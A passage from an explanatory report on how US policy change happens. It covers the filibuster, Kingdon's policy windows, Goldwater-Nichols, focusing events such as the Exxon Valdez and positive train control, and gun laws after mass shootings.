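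To find out why priorities failed, two research assistants independently traced where each one had stopped. A bill might never leave committee, for example, or the chambers might pass versions that they could not reconcile. The assistants initially disagreed on about a quarter of the cases, which the team resolved. Curry and Lee attributed a failure to the filibuster even when no vote took place, if the majority had held back because it expected fewer than 60 votes. They still found that disagreement within the majority party was a more common cause of failure than the filibuster.

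This finding bears on the current dispute over the 60-vote threshold. In July 2026 President Donald Trump was pressing Senate Republicans, who held only 53 seats, to abolish it (Phillips, *The debate over ending the filibuster in the Senate*, 2026). The majority leader, John Thune, kept it. Democrats are due to take control of both chambers in January 2027, according to Cole in *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster*. On 1 December their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said his caucus would discuss the rule "at great length", as quoted by the conservative outlet RedState in *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement* (2026).

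In the original example, lowering the threshold from 60 votes to 51 would move the pivot from 41 to 50 and let a law at 45 become stricter. A vetoed bill would still need two-thirds of both chambers. Curry and Lee expect that abolishing the filibuster would let a party with unified control pass some bills that now fail, but fewer than many supporters of abolition hope.

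## Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the window model of reform in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of health and transport policy in Washington. A policy window is a limited period when lawmakers are unusually likely to take up a proposal. Using one requires a recognised problem, an available solution and favourable politics.

Cairney and Jones (2016) explain in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* that Kingdon adapted the "garbage can" model of organisations, which earlier researchers had developed by studying universities. In that model, problems, solutions and opportunities to decide arise separately, and participants combine whatever is at hand rather than defining a problem and then searching for the best answer.

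Policymakers behave this way partly because they have very little time and often work out what they want only late in the process. They also face ambiguity, which Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer (2022), in *Travelling Far and Wide?*, distinguish from uncertainty. More data can reduce uncertainty, but it can't resolve ambiguity, such as whether COVID-19 was mainly a health, economic or civil rights issue.

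### Problems, proposals and politics

Kingdon called the three ingredients streams because he thought they developed largely independently. In the problem stream, people argue about which conditions the government should address. A bad condition can last for decades without anyone in power treating it as a problem. Policymakers may notice it because of a worsening indicator such as the crime rate, a focusing event such as a serious accident, or feedback on an existing programme, for example from an evaluation or the officials who run it.

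Someone still has to persuade policymakers that the condition calls for action, and later scholars call this person a problem broker. In *Institutions in the politics of policy change*, Bolukbasi and Yıldırım (2022) expect the executive to have an advantage in this role where power is concentrated, and smaller groups to have a better chance of competing where there are many veto points.

In the policy stream, civil servants, academics, interest groups and consultants develop, criticise and combine proposals. Kingdon compared this to natural selection. Proposals tend to survive if specialists consider them technically feasible and consistent with their own values, if the cost is tolerable, and if politicians seem likely to accept them. Much of the work is "softening up", which means discussing and revising an idea until people get used to it. A commission report that nobody acts on may still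 contribute to this.

Softening up takes years, whereas attention can shift to a new problem within days, so a proposal usually has to be ready beforehand.

The politics stream consists of who holds office, what organised interests want and the "national mood", meaning what politicians believe the public thinks. In a study of German labour-market reforms, Reimut Zohlnhöfer found that leading politicians had misjudged the mood. *From policy theory to application*, a draft guide for researchers by Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, gives the most weight to the government and parliament, since they have to adopt the proposal. A majority need not exist at this point if a minister or an influential member of parliament supports the proposal and is willing to build one.

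### How a window opens and closes

Even when all three streams are ready, someone has to connect them. Kingdon called this coupling and saw it as the work of the policy entrepreneur, a person who invests time, reputation or money in getting a particular proposal adopted. The entrepreneur combines a problem, a proposal and a favourable political moment into one case for action.

Entrepreneurs usually have the proposal first and look for a problem to attach it to. Someone who has wanted road pricing for 20 years might present it as a remedy for congestion, then for air pollution and later a budget shortfall. Persistence, good connections and negotiating skill help, but Kingdon doubted that entrepreneurs could create their own opportunities and compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave.

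According to Herweg and colleagues, a window can open in the problem stream or the politics stream but not in the policy stream. On this view, a commission can't open a window simply by writing a good report. Cairney and Jones consider it slightly more possible for a report to help open one, because they think attention may also shift to a problem when people sense that a well-developed solution already exists.

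In a problem window, an entrepreneur has to show that the proposal would help with the problem that has just drawn attention. In a political window, the entrepreneur argues that the proposal suits the new government or public mood. For example, a physician who believed in the benefits of exercise became the minister responsible for schools in the Canadian province of Alberta, and schools there introduced daily physical activity. Walk-to-school schemes, which would also have made children more active, did not get the same support.

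A policy window closes when policymakers stop paying attention. Another issue may take over the agenda, or an important supporter may leave office. Lawmakers may also pass something modest and consider the matter settled. Failure can also close the window, since politicians who have spent months on an unsuccessful bill are less willing to try again.

### Predictable and unpredictable windows

Bolukbasi and Yıldırım describe problem windows as unpredictable and political windows as more predictable, because elections follow a calendar. This is a useful rule of thumb, but both kinds of window have exceptions.

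| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Opened by a problem | A law is due to expire, or a pension fund is running short | An accident or scandal occurs |
| Opened by politics | An election is due, or a new Congress begins | A minister resigns, or the public mood turns |

Reformers can have a bill ready for a predictable window, but their opponents and others with proposals can prepare too. A law's expiry date doesn't guarantee prompt action. Congress took ten years to replace the rail safety authorization that expired in 1998.

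The categories can also combine. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government in Germany had promised to reduce unemployment to a specific number, but it did not address the issue until about half a year before the next scheduled election. The unemployment figures alone had not prompted it to act. Zohlnhöfer argues that Schröder came to believe doing nothing would endanger his re-election.

### From the agenda to a decision

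Kingdon's theory covers only how proposals reach the agenda, a stage in which policy entrepreneurs try to connect them to problems. Other scholars have since added a second stage, in which a proposal's arrival on the agenda opens a "decision window". A political entrepreneur, who must hold an elected leadership position, then tries to assemble the votes to pass the proposal. To get it past the veto points, they may offer concessions, negotiate package deals or describe it more appealingly.

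The second stage can take far longer than the first. China put a revision of its infectious diseases law on the legislative agenda in early 2020, in response to COVID-19. Jialin Li and Annemieke van den Dool note in *Multiple Streams Framework*, a set of abstracts for a 2025 International Public Policy Association panel, that its adoption was delayed for more than four years. The pandemic was severe enough to get attention, so a lack of urgency probably doesn't explain the delay.

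Must-pass bills, such as a budget or defence authorisation, matter mainly at this second stage. If influential members already support a proposal, they can attach it to such a bill without finding separate floor time for it, but the bill gives lawmakers no new reason to care about the problem. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission got some of its proposals passed this way. The defence authorisation is annual, so sponsors who miss one can prepare for the next.

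This route requires the leaders of the committee that writes the bill to be willing to include the proposal. They are less likely to accept one that could start a fight serious enough to endanger the rest of the bill.

### The Goldwater-Nichols Act

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganised the US military, followed decades of studies. Before it passed, the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps, together with a chairman, advised the president as the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They normally gave advice only when all five agreed, so each service could block a position it disliked.

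This system dated from the Second World War. Congress largely took the Navy's side when it reorganised the military in 1947, and later presidents made only limited changes. Studies for Presidents Kennedy, Nixon and Carter called for reform. In *Has It Worked?*, Locher (2001) blames the long delay on an alliance between the services and Congress, whose members had more influence over bases and shipbuilding when military authority was divided. Locher knew the subject well but was not a neutral observer, because he had led the Senate staff work on the act.

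Meanwhile, the services had trouble working together. In April 1980 they tried to rescue 53 American hostages in Iran. The units had trained separately and first met in the Iranian desert, where they had incompatible radios and no agreed plan. Helicopter failures forced them to abandon the mission, and eight servicemen died in a collision as the force left.

#### From Jones's testimony to the 1986 law

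On 3 February 1982 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General David Jones, told the House Armed Services Committee that the military's organisation was inadequate. Locher paraphrases him as saying that the system was broken and Congress would have to mandate reform. *The Campaign for Goldwater-Nichols* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) quotes milder testimony, in which Jones said he would work first with the other chiefs and then with the administration, possibly on proposals for legislation.

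The House passed a reorganisation bill that August, but support inside the military was already disappearing. Jones and two other chiefs finished their terms that summer, and the new chairman, John Vessey, opposed reform. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did not think organisation was a problem. Late in 1982 the chiefs recommended against major changes, and Weinberger and President Ronald Reagan supported their recommendation. By mid-1983 all five chiefs were opposed to reform. Navy Secretary John Lehman warned that strengthening the chairman would create "a Prussian-style general staff". John Tower, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, blocked the House's efforts.

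In October 1983 a bomb destroyed the Marine barracks in Beirut. Two days later US forces invaded Grenada, where some units could not communicate because their equipment was incompatible. Tower still did not let a bill through.

He retired in January 1985. His successor, Barry Goldwater, made reorganisation his top priority and worked closely with the committee's senior Democrat, Sam Nunn. Les Aspin, another supporter, became chair of the House committee, where William Nichols was already leading the effort. In October Admiral William Crowe, who also favoured reform, became chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

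That month Locher's team published a 645-page staff study. At Nunn's suggestion, it included some extreme options, such as abolishing the Joint Chiefs, to make the senators' eventual bill look moderate. On the morning the committee began its markup in February 1986, it received eight letters from military leaders, of which only Crowe's supported the bill. The committee still approved the bill unanimously in March.

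Reagan then overrode Weinberger's objections and endorsed reorganisation, citing a commission led by David Packard, a businessman and former deputy defense secretary. He signed the final bill on 1 October 1986. It made the chairman the president's principal military adviser and gave more authority to the commanders who lead forces from several services.

| Development | Stream |
|---|---|
| Studies for Kennedy, Nixon and Carter | Policy |
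| Failed rescue in Iran, 1980 | Problem |
| Jones's testimony, February 1982 | Problem, as feedback from inside |
| New chiefs and the administration oppose reform, 1982–83 | Politics |
| Beirut and Grenada, October 1983 | Problem |
| Goldwater and Aspin become committee chairs, 1985 | Politics |
| Senate staff study, October 1985 | Policy |
| Packard Commission endorses similar changes | Policy and politics |

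#### What the streams explain

The model explains well why reform failed in 1983 and 1984. Policymakers had heard about the problem, experts had worked out several solutions, and Nichols was promoting a bill in the House, but the administration and Tower blocked it. Reform passed less than two years after the committee leadership changed.

This sequence also casts doubt on the simpler explanation in the opening statement of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 114-316*, which attributes the act to "a series of military failures". Some of those failures, including the one in Iran, came before Jones's testimony. But Beirut and Grenada came more than a year after the House had passed its first bill and almost three years before the act became law. They may have strengthened the case for reform, but they did not put it on the House's agenda.

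A veto-point explanation accounts for this case almost as well as Kingdon's does, since Tower had blocked the bill and then left. But Kingdon's streams also help explain why Goldwater had well-developed proposals to work from and why Reagan changed his position. The Packard Commission's report was mostly about weapons purchasing, and the press was then full of stories about waste, such as the Air Force's $7,000 coffeepots. White House officials presented Reagan's endorsement as part of his commitment to reducing waste. Supporters could therefore link reorganisation to waste as well as to poor cooperation in combat.

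The connection did more to help the bill than to reduce the waste. Fifteen years later, Locher judged that the act had been very successful for military operations but that its "business" reforms had not worked.

Some of the model's terms describe the case without explaining much. Kingdon wrote that one can nearly always identify one person, or at most a few, central to a proposal's progress. Here the candidates include Jones, Goldwater, Nunn, Nichols, Locher and Archie Barrett, a House staff member who had written a critical study of the services' influence. Calling them all entrepreneurs does not explain why Goldwater chose to fight a defense secretary from his own party.

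The streams were also not very independent, because Locher's team developed policy options for the same two senators who were trying to build a majority. Herweg and colleagues reply to this kind of objection by treating independence as a conceptual device that lets researchers analyse the streams separately even when they overlap. This makes the model easier to use, but evidence of overlap no longer counts against it.

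Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose theory of policy change builds on Kingdon's, put less weight on gradual softening up. They argue that radical reform can happen quickly when a proposal reaches an institution less committed to existing policy. General Jones's decision to take his proposal from the Pentagon to Congress fits this idea only partly, because Congress had protected the services' independence for decades and took more than four years after his testimony to pass the bill.

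### Testing the model

Kingdon's model is easy to apply, which has made it popular but has probably made its applications less rigorous. Michael Jones and colleagues reviewed 1,933 citations of it published since 2000 and found 311 articles that applied it. Most did so superficially, according to Cairney and Jones. Jones and colleagues also found that researchers used the same terms without agreeing on what they meant. In a review of research on the European Union, every study defined the politics stream differently.

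Cairney and Jones looked more closely at 41 articles, drawn mainly from a list that Nikolaos Zahariadis, one of the framework's leading advocates, had selected to show its promise. Few made a sophisticated contribution to theory, and some did not show a full understanding of Kingdon's concepts. Cairney and Jones suggest this is partly because a researcher can read one book, or even a couple of chapters, and produce a publishable case study without testing a hypothesis.

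*Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, 2024) counted 334 applications of the multiple streams model published between 2014 and 2022. The annual number rose from 19 to 59, and the studies covered 66 countries. The count shows that the model is widely used but does not measure how often its predictions were right.

#### Finding windows after the fact

Critics object that researchers identify a window only after a law has passed. Researchers can treat almost any event or election before a successful reform as the window, and they can explain a failed reform by saying that the politics wasn't ready or that the entrepreneur lacked skill. No result would then count against the model. Paul Sabatier, who helped create the advocacy coalition framework, complained in 2007 that the model's lack of explicit hypotheses made it hard to falsify.

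Herweg and colleagues respond with the specific hypothesis that an issue is more likely to reach the agenda if a window opens, all three streams are ready and an entrepreneur promotes the change. They also specify what a researcher would need to observe.

| Element | Condition |
|---|---|
| Problem stream ready | An indicator, event or feedback drew attention, and a broker got policymakers to see a problem |
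| Policy stream ready | At least one proposal is feasible, affordable, consistent with specialists' values and acceptable to decision-makers |
| Politics stream ready | A leading politician actively supports the proposal and will try to build a majority |
| Problem window | Policymakers also believed that the problem threatened their re-election |
| Political window | The membership of the government or parliament changed, or the national mood shifted |
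| Entrepreneur present | Someone invested time, energy, reputation or money in the proposal |

Researchers can check some of these conditions without knowing whether the reform succeeded. For instance, one study identified Lisa Jackson, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, as a climate policy entrepreneur partly because she gave far more speeches on the subject than her predecessor.

Under these definitions, Beirut and Grenada opened a problem window for Goldwater-Nichols only if policymakers thought they might lose an election by leaving the military's organisation alone. That seems unlikely, since Reagan easily won re-election a year later while his administration still opposed reform. The change of committee chairs in 1985 fits a political window better. Herweg and colleagues give elections and changes of minister as examples, so whether a new committee chair counts is a matter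 of judgement. In Congress it probably should, because chairs have so much control over which bills advance.

Other conditions are hard to apply. The test for the policy stream includes whether a proposal is "acceptable to decision-makers", which overlaps with the politics stream. Evidence about what policymakers believed often comes from memoirs and interviews produced after the outcome was known. Herweg and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have no established way to observe coupling itself.

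#### Comparing windows with and without reform

Clear definitions are not enough if windows are open most of the time. Suppose a researcher studies 96 months with an election every two years, and counts the 12 months after each of the four elections as a political window, for a total of 48 months. If accidents and worsening indicators open problem windows during half of the remaining 48 months, a window is open for 72 of the 96 months, or 75% of the period.

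If windows are open about three-quarters of the time, about 15 of 20 laws passed at random times will pass while one is open, even if windows make no difference. As with crises, only a comparison with the months when no window was open could show whether windows matter.

Relatively few studies examine windows that closed without reform. Zahariadis looked at six possible openings for privatising British Rail between 1974 and 1992. Privatisation came only in 1993, so most of them must have closed without it. He found that policy entrepreneurs' position and strategy made an important difference.

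In a 2025 abstract, Clyde Maningo describes a Philippine bill against discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. Its supporters had a solution ready, but opponents recast the bill as a threat to families and religious values, and elected officials feared that backing it would hurt them politically. This fits the idea that having a proposal ready is not enough to get a reform passed. It also shows how flexible the model can be, because Maningo places the obstacles in all three streams at once.

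Rob DeLeo's study of Northern Ireland, in the same IPPA collection, has a design better suited to testing the model. DeLeo starts with three outside evaluations of the region's economic development agency, from 2009, 2021 and 2022, and examines whether each led to more attention in the Northern Ireland Assembly and the UK Parliament. Because DeLeo chose the possible windows by the evaluations rather than by resulting laws, the study could show that feedback failed to open a window.

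## Focusing events

Accidents and disasters can suddenly open a policy window. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and defined "focusing event" as most researchers now use the term.

Warnement (2015), in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*, quotes Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The event must be sudden and relatively rare. It must cause harm or suggest that greater harm could follow, so near misses, including some AI incidents, would meet this condition. The harm must fall, or threaten to fall, on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time, so the people who normally run a policy area cannot prepare a response before everyone else hears about it.

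Kingdon had used the term "focusing event" more broadly, to include a policymaker's personal experience or a symbol that suddenly caught on, such as the CAT scanner as a sign of rising medical costs. Birkland prefers to leave these out because they don't happen at an identifiable time and place.

He calls an event that fits his definition a "potential" focusing event, because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention it will get. This lets researchers count the events that had no effect.

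### From attention to action

An air crash that kills 200 people gets far more attention than 200 fatal car accidents, because the harm happens all at once. People who had never thought about the risk want to know what went wrong, and committee chairs have a reason to hold hearings.

Groups that already wanted change try to use this attention to argue that existing policy failed and that their proposal would have prevented the harm. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified to Congress more often than before and were more likely to name particular spills, according to *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019). Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they preferred to discuss oil spills in general.

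Opponents usually gain from delay. Birkland borrows Anthony Downs's term "alarmed discovery" for the period when people have just noticed a problem and want something done. If opponents can prolong the debate past this period, it turns to what the remedy would cost and who would pay.

Both sides also compete to explain what happened. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant and partly melted. The accident did no visible damage and, by most accounts, killed nobody, so supporters of nuclear power could present it as proof that backup safety systems worked. They were much more willing to testify about it than the oil industry was about the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

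The most publicized explanation for an event may not lead to a law. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, journalists and politicians blamed easy access to guns, violent entertainment, lax parenting and a lack of money for prevention programmes. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that the resulting federal legislation focused on harsher penalties for school shooters and money for school security and violence prevention. Congress can't easily restrict entertainment and doesn't run the schools.

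Attention to a focusing event fades, whether or not a law has passed. Witnesses and members of Congress mentioned Three Mile Island 52 times in hearings in 1979–80, but only three times in 1987–88.

Birkland originally assumed that a focusing event would clarify a problem's causes and so narrow the debate, but he now thinks people can receive more information and still disagree about what it means. In a field where disasters are common, specialists may learn almost nothing new from another one. Greater clarity could even make reform harder, because compromise often depends on some vagueness about what a law will do.

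In his revised view, a focusing event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it doesn't guarantee any change. People can easily mistake an existing trend for an effect of the event. For example, Baumgartner and Jones found that the political alliance behind American nuclear power had already collapsed by 1974, before the accident at Three Mile Island that many people believe ended the industry's expansion.

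### What has to be ready beforehand

As with other policy windows, an event helps a reform most when a proposal already exists, and Warnement notes that such proposals often come from earlier disasters. Airline bombings and crashes had already prompted debate over many of the aviation security measures that Congress adopted after the September 2001 attacks. Similarly, the thalidomide scandal revived a drug bill that was already before Congress in 1962.

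A proposal also needs organised supporters who keep pressing for it. Most voters have little reason to study an unlikely accident, while the companies that would pay to prevent it follow the subject constantly. A disaster narrows this gap in attention for a few months, and victims' families, unions or professional associations can keep it from widening again as soon as reporters leave.

Some disasters are less likely than others to produce such a constituency. Warnement expects earthquakes to mobilise fewer outside groups than hurricanes, because the remedies for earthquakes are technical and discussed mostly by specialists.

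Birkland acknowledges in *Multiple Streams, Focusing Events, and the Policy Process* that his original models concentrated on the characteristics of events and left out the state of the policy and politics streams. This is a serious omission, because two accidents that kill the same number of people may have very different effects if one happens while a bill is waiting for a final vote and the other before anyone has drafted one.

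### The Exxon Valdez and oil-spill liability

On 24 March 1989 the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled more than 10 million gallons of crude oil. It was the largest spill in US history at the time.

Congress had been trying since 1975 to pass a national law on who should pay for oil spills. Several existing laws covered different sources of oil and set different limits on a company's liability. Both chambers had supported a more uniform system, but they could not agree on preemption, or whether the federal law should override state laws. House bills would have replaced state liability rules with a national limit, which suited shipping and oil companies, but leading senators wanted states to keep the power to impose stricter rules.

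Much of the eventual law already existed in some form. In 1986 Congress had created a trust fund to pay for spills but had never passed the further legislation needed to collect and spend the money. Representative Walter Jones introduced the bill that became the Oil Pollution Act on 16 March 1989, eight days before the accident.

The deadlock had continued after at least one earlier disaster. In December 1976 the tanker Argo Merchant broke up off Massachusetts with more than seven million gallons of oil on board, but the wind carried most of the oil out to sea. In 1989 oil coated beaches, birds and sea mammals in a place many Americans considered untouched wilderness, and television crews could send pictures across the country immediately. Birkland thinks the same spill would have been less shocking in an industrial area.

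Even so, the Oil Pollution Act took almost 17 months to become law. *From Santa Barbara to the Exxon Valdez* (2017) lists *Congressional Quarterly* headlines from the period. On 8 April 1989 the magazine reported that the spill might help the effort to pass a liability law, but by 20 May its headline was "Deadlock Likely to Continue". The House passed its bill in November by 375 votes to 5, after a day of mostly close votes on related measures. Negotiators from the two chambers reached a deal in late June 1990, and President George H. W. Bush signed the act on 18 August.

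| Before the spill | What the 1990 act did |
|---|---|
| A trust fund existed but could not operate | Allowed the fund to collect and spend money |
| The chambers disagreed about preempting state liability laws | Let states keep stricter rules |
| The general federal limit for an oil tanker was $150 per gross ton | Raised it to $1,200 per gross ton for most tankers |
| Single-hull tankers were legal | Required double hulls on new tankers and phased out most others |

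The spill probably had the most influence on state law and double hulls, the second and fourth rows. House members who had wanted one national limit found it harder to justify protecting oil companies from state law, and double hulls were an obvious response to a tanker striking a reef. By contrast, the trust fund proposal was already complete and needed only a vote.

Other events could explain the timing. Senator George Mitchell, who had long opposed preempting state laws, became majority leader in January 1989, before the Exxon Valdez spill. Tankers also spilled oil off Rhode Island, California and Texas while Congress was working on the bill, which kept the subject in the news. But some evidence for the Exxon Valdez's influence dates from before the spill. During the deadlock, some frustrated supporters of a liability law had predicted that only a catastrophic spill would end it.

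### Positive train control

The campaign for train control began with a collision between two commuter trains at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. The collision killed four people and injured 43, according to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019). The crew of one train had failed to wait in a siding for the other to pass.

The modern system, positive train control, stops or slows a train to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, entry into a work zone and movement through a switch left in the wrong position. The NTSB included some version of the proposal on its "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements almost every year from 2001, according to the Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*.

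Trains magazine reported that the 154 accidents in the NTSB's count killed 305 people and injured 6,883 over 50 years. That is about three accidents a year, with an average of two deaths in each. Few of them were likely to hold national attention for long, and they were easy to blame on crew mistakes. But the cost of equipping the network was large and fell on a few railroads, all of which could oppose it.

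Chatsworth was different because it killed 25 people and injured 102 (Transportation Safety Board of Canada, *Positive train control system*, 2026) at once. It also had a competing explanation, since investigators found that the commuter train's engineer had been sending text messages when he passed a red signal. If that was the problem, restricting phones was a far cheaper remedy than equipping tens of thousands of miles of track, and the federal regulator restricted them within weeks.

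Congress went further than the phone restrictions, probably because it had almost finished a broader bill, and the crash gave the two chambers a reason to settle their remaining differences quickly. If the crash had happened in 2003, before the House and Senate had written the bill's provisions, the phone restrictions might have been the main result.

James Hall, a former NTSB chairman, said it had taken a "tombstone mentality" to push Congress to act. This is partly true, but most of the 154 accidents were not followed by any mandate. Earlier accidents helped build the case for train control but did not produce a law.

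The mandate eventually applied to 41 railroads and about 60,000 of the network's 140,000 miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Installation was slow, and another fatal accident did not speed it up. In May 2015 an Amtrak train took a curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people. Train control would have slowed it down. That October, Congress postponed the deadline by three years, after railroads warned they could not meet it and might have to suspend services.

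By then the railroads had a strong argument they had lacked in 2008, that enforcing the original deadline could have stopped passenger trains. At an event marking 50 years since the Darien collision, Jennifer Homendy of the NTSB was still asking for "no more extensions, no more excuses", Metro Magazine reported. The railroads finished in December 2020.

### Evidence from many disasters

The Oil Pollution Act and the train-control mandate are well known because they passed, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens after a disaster.

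Nohrstedt and colleagues studied 85 countries and found no general link between disasters and better disaster policy. They drew on records of 10,976 natural hazard events from 1970 to 2011, but used most of these to establish what was normal for each country, because the policy scores covered only the eight years from 2007 to 2015. The result held across baselines of 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, different types of disaster and different levels of national income. Countries with unusually high economic losses tended to report less improvement than the others.

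The finding is less damaging to Birkland's theory than it may seem. An event could enter the database if it killed ten people or affected 100, so many of the 10,976 were too ordinary to be focusing events. Severity was also measured relative to each country's long-run average. Australia's death toll for 2007–2011 was almost three times its average, but that meant only 21 recorded deaths. Canada had 15, less than half its average. Neither country's policy scores changed much, and there is little reason to expect either death toll to have led to major reform.

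#### Votes in Congress after five disasters

Another test is closer to lawmaking. It examines how members of the US House voted after five environmental disasters. These were Three Mile Island, the Exxon Valdez, the discovery of toxic waste under homes at Love Canal in New York, the chemical leak at Bhopal in India and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl. The data covered 380 votes between 1973 and 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, considered important. Fifteen of these votes came soon after one of the disasters and were on related measures.

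The analysis compared each member's votes on these 15 measures with their votes on other environmental issues in the same year. Support was 5.4 percentage points lower on the 15 measures, when it should have been higher if disasters made politicians more willing to regulate. Members were also 2.1 percentage points more likely to miss those votes (the average absence rate was 9.8%), perhaps because some opponents did not want a record of voting against a popular cause.

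The most plausible explanation for the lower support is that the disaster-related bills were more ambitious. Their sponsors took the pro-environment side in 73% of votes over the whole period, compared with 57% for sponsors of the other bills. In a smaller set of votes with a known sponsor, the drop in support was 3.3 points. Adjusting for the sponsor's voting record reduced it to 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

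Support can fall even when everyone becomes more favourable to regulation. The 100 legislators from the pivot example are spread from 1 to 100. Suppose the current law is at 45 and a disaster moves every legislator up by 10.

| Situation | Proposed rule | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Before the disaster | 55 | 50 |
| After the disaster, same bill | 55 | 60 |
| After the disaster, more ambitious bill | 81 | 47 |

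The disaster created enough support to pass the original bill, but the sponsor lost by asking for too much. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly conclude that the disaster had reduced support for regulation.

Members' responses also varied widely between disasters. They were 15 points more likely to take the pro-environment side on measures related to Love Canal than on other environmental measures that year, but 27 points less likely to do so on measures related to Chernobyl. Members who received no campaign money from corporations became an average of 5.7 points more supportive after disasters. Support fell as the corporate share of a member's contributions rose.

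In 1975 and again in 1987, the House voted on similar proposals to make the nuclear industry pay more for accidents. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened between the two votes, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Of the 129 members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting higher liability to opposing it, and only five switched the other way. The proposals were not identical, and much else changed in those 12 years, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that accidents simply convert opponents.

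All these results depend on which votes the League chose. Its scorecard usually leaves out measures that nearly everyone supports, so it probably omits the 375–5 vote on the oil-spill bill. Voting records also can't show whether a disaster helped get a bill to the floor. The evidence for that effect is better, since the number of hearings on nuclear accidents, oil spills and hazardous waste rose sharply in the years when disasters occurred.

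#### What historians credit

Matt Grossmann's *Artists of the Possible* (2014) starts from policy changes rather than events, and pools historians' accounts of hundreds of significant changes in US policy since 1945. The historians give most of the credit to presidents, legislators and interest groups who built coalitions and compromised, and much less to public opinion.

This makes it less likely that disasters usually bring reform by creating public demand that politicians can't resist. A disaster may matter more because it changes what concessions insiders can win from one another, as it did when House negotiators gave way on state oil-spill laws. However, histories of enacted laws can't show how many disasters had no effect.

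### Mass shootings and gun laws

Even when an event leads to new laws, those laws may do the opposite of what its victims or the best-known reformers want. American gun laws are the clearest example.

Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin collected more than 20,000 firearm bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws from the 50 states, covering 1990 to 2014. Poliquin explains in The Conversation's *Gun control fails quickly in Congress after each mass shooting* that they compared gun laws before and after mass shootings in the affected states with those in all other states. State legislatures considered 15% more firearm bills in the year after a shooting.

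In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. The researchers found no significant effect in states with Democratic-controlled legislatures.

This makes sense if the two parties draw different lessons from the same event. A legislator who thinks easy access to guns causes shootings will want to restrict it. One who thinks armed citizens can stop an attacker will want more people to carry guns, and a shooting makes both proposals seem more urgent.

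The design is better than most in this field because states without a shooting show what might have happened anyway. But it can miss part of the effect, since a sufficiently shocking attack also influences distant states. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following March, South Dakota, more than a thousand miles away, passed a law that let school boards arm staff and volunteers. Connecticut tightened its gun laws in April.

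#### The 2013 background-check vote

The shooting at Sandy Hook also gave Congress a strong reason to act. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed extending background checks to sales at gun shows and online. Their proposal was specific, and polls found that a large majority of Americans supported wider checks. But on 17 April 2013 it received 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

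Birkland's mechanism worked up to that point. The event had drawn attention, groups had mobilised and a proposal had reached the floor, but the senators who could block it had not changed their minds. Poliquin argues in The Fulcrum that senators from Republican-controlled states who supported gun control would have been at odds with the voters they needed for re-election. National opinion helped little because senators from those states held the decisive votes.

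Party control doesn't always determine the outcome. About three weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland in February 2018, Florida's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and let courts remove guns from dangerous people. In 2022, after mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a law that required more thorough checks on buyers under 21. The Senate approved it 65 to 33. Its changes to background checks were much narrower than those in the 2013 proposal, which may be why it reached 60 votes.

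Better organisation may also have helped. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expected supporters of stricter laws to have specific policies ready whenever the issue made the news, something earlier gun-control campaigns could not do.

### Why some disasters matter and most do not

The successes and the weak averages are compatible if a disaster has a large effect only under certain conditions. Suppose 100 disasters occur. In ten, a well-developed bill is already close to passing, and the disaster raises its chance from 20% to 70%. In the other 90, there is no such bill, and the chance of reform is 10% with or without the disaster.

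| | Disasters | Reforms expected without the disaster | Reforms expected with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill close to passing | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| No such bill | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 11 | 16 |

The average effect is 50 percentage points for the ten bills that were close, but only five points across all the bills, which could easily go undetected in a study of 85 countries. The average would be smaller still if some disasters led to stricter rules and others to looser ones, because the two effects would offset each other in a study that measured only whether rules became stricter.

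Eleven of the 16 reforms that follow a disaster would have happened anyway, so it would usually be wrong to credit the disaster for the reform.

As with policy windows, researchers can test this explanation fairly only if they record the conditions before the event. In some cases they could have done so. By August 2008 both chambers of Congress had passed train-control provisions, so an observer could have predicted that a serious rail accident would speed up the final bill. In November 2012, a month before Sandy Hook, an observer could have seen how few Republican senators supported stricter gun laws and predicted that even a horrific shooting might leave a bill short of 60 votes.

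## Organised opposition and coalitions

In February 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, concluded that looser regulation of airlines could save passengers $1.4 billion a year (Ascik, 1978, *Airline Deregulation*). That was a little over $6 for each American, too little to prompt most people to write to a senator. The eleven large airlines on the main interstate routes had far more at stake.

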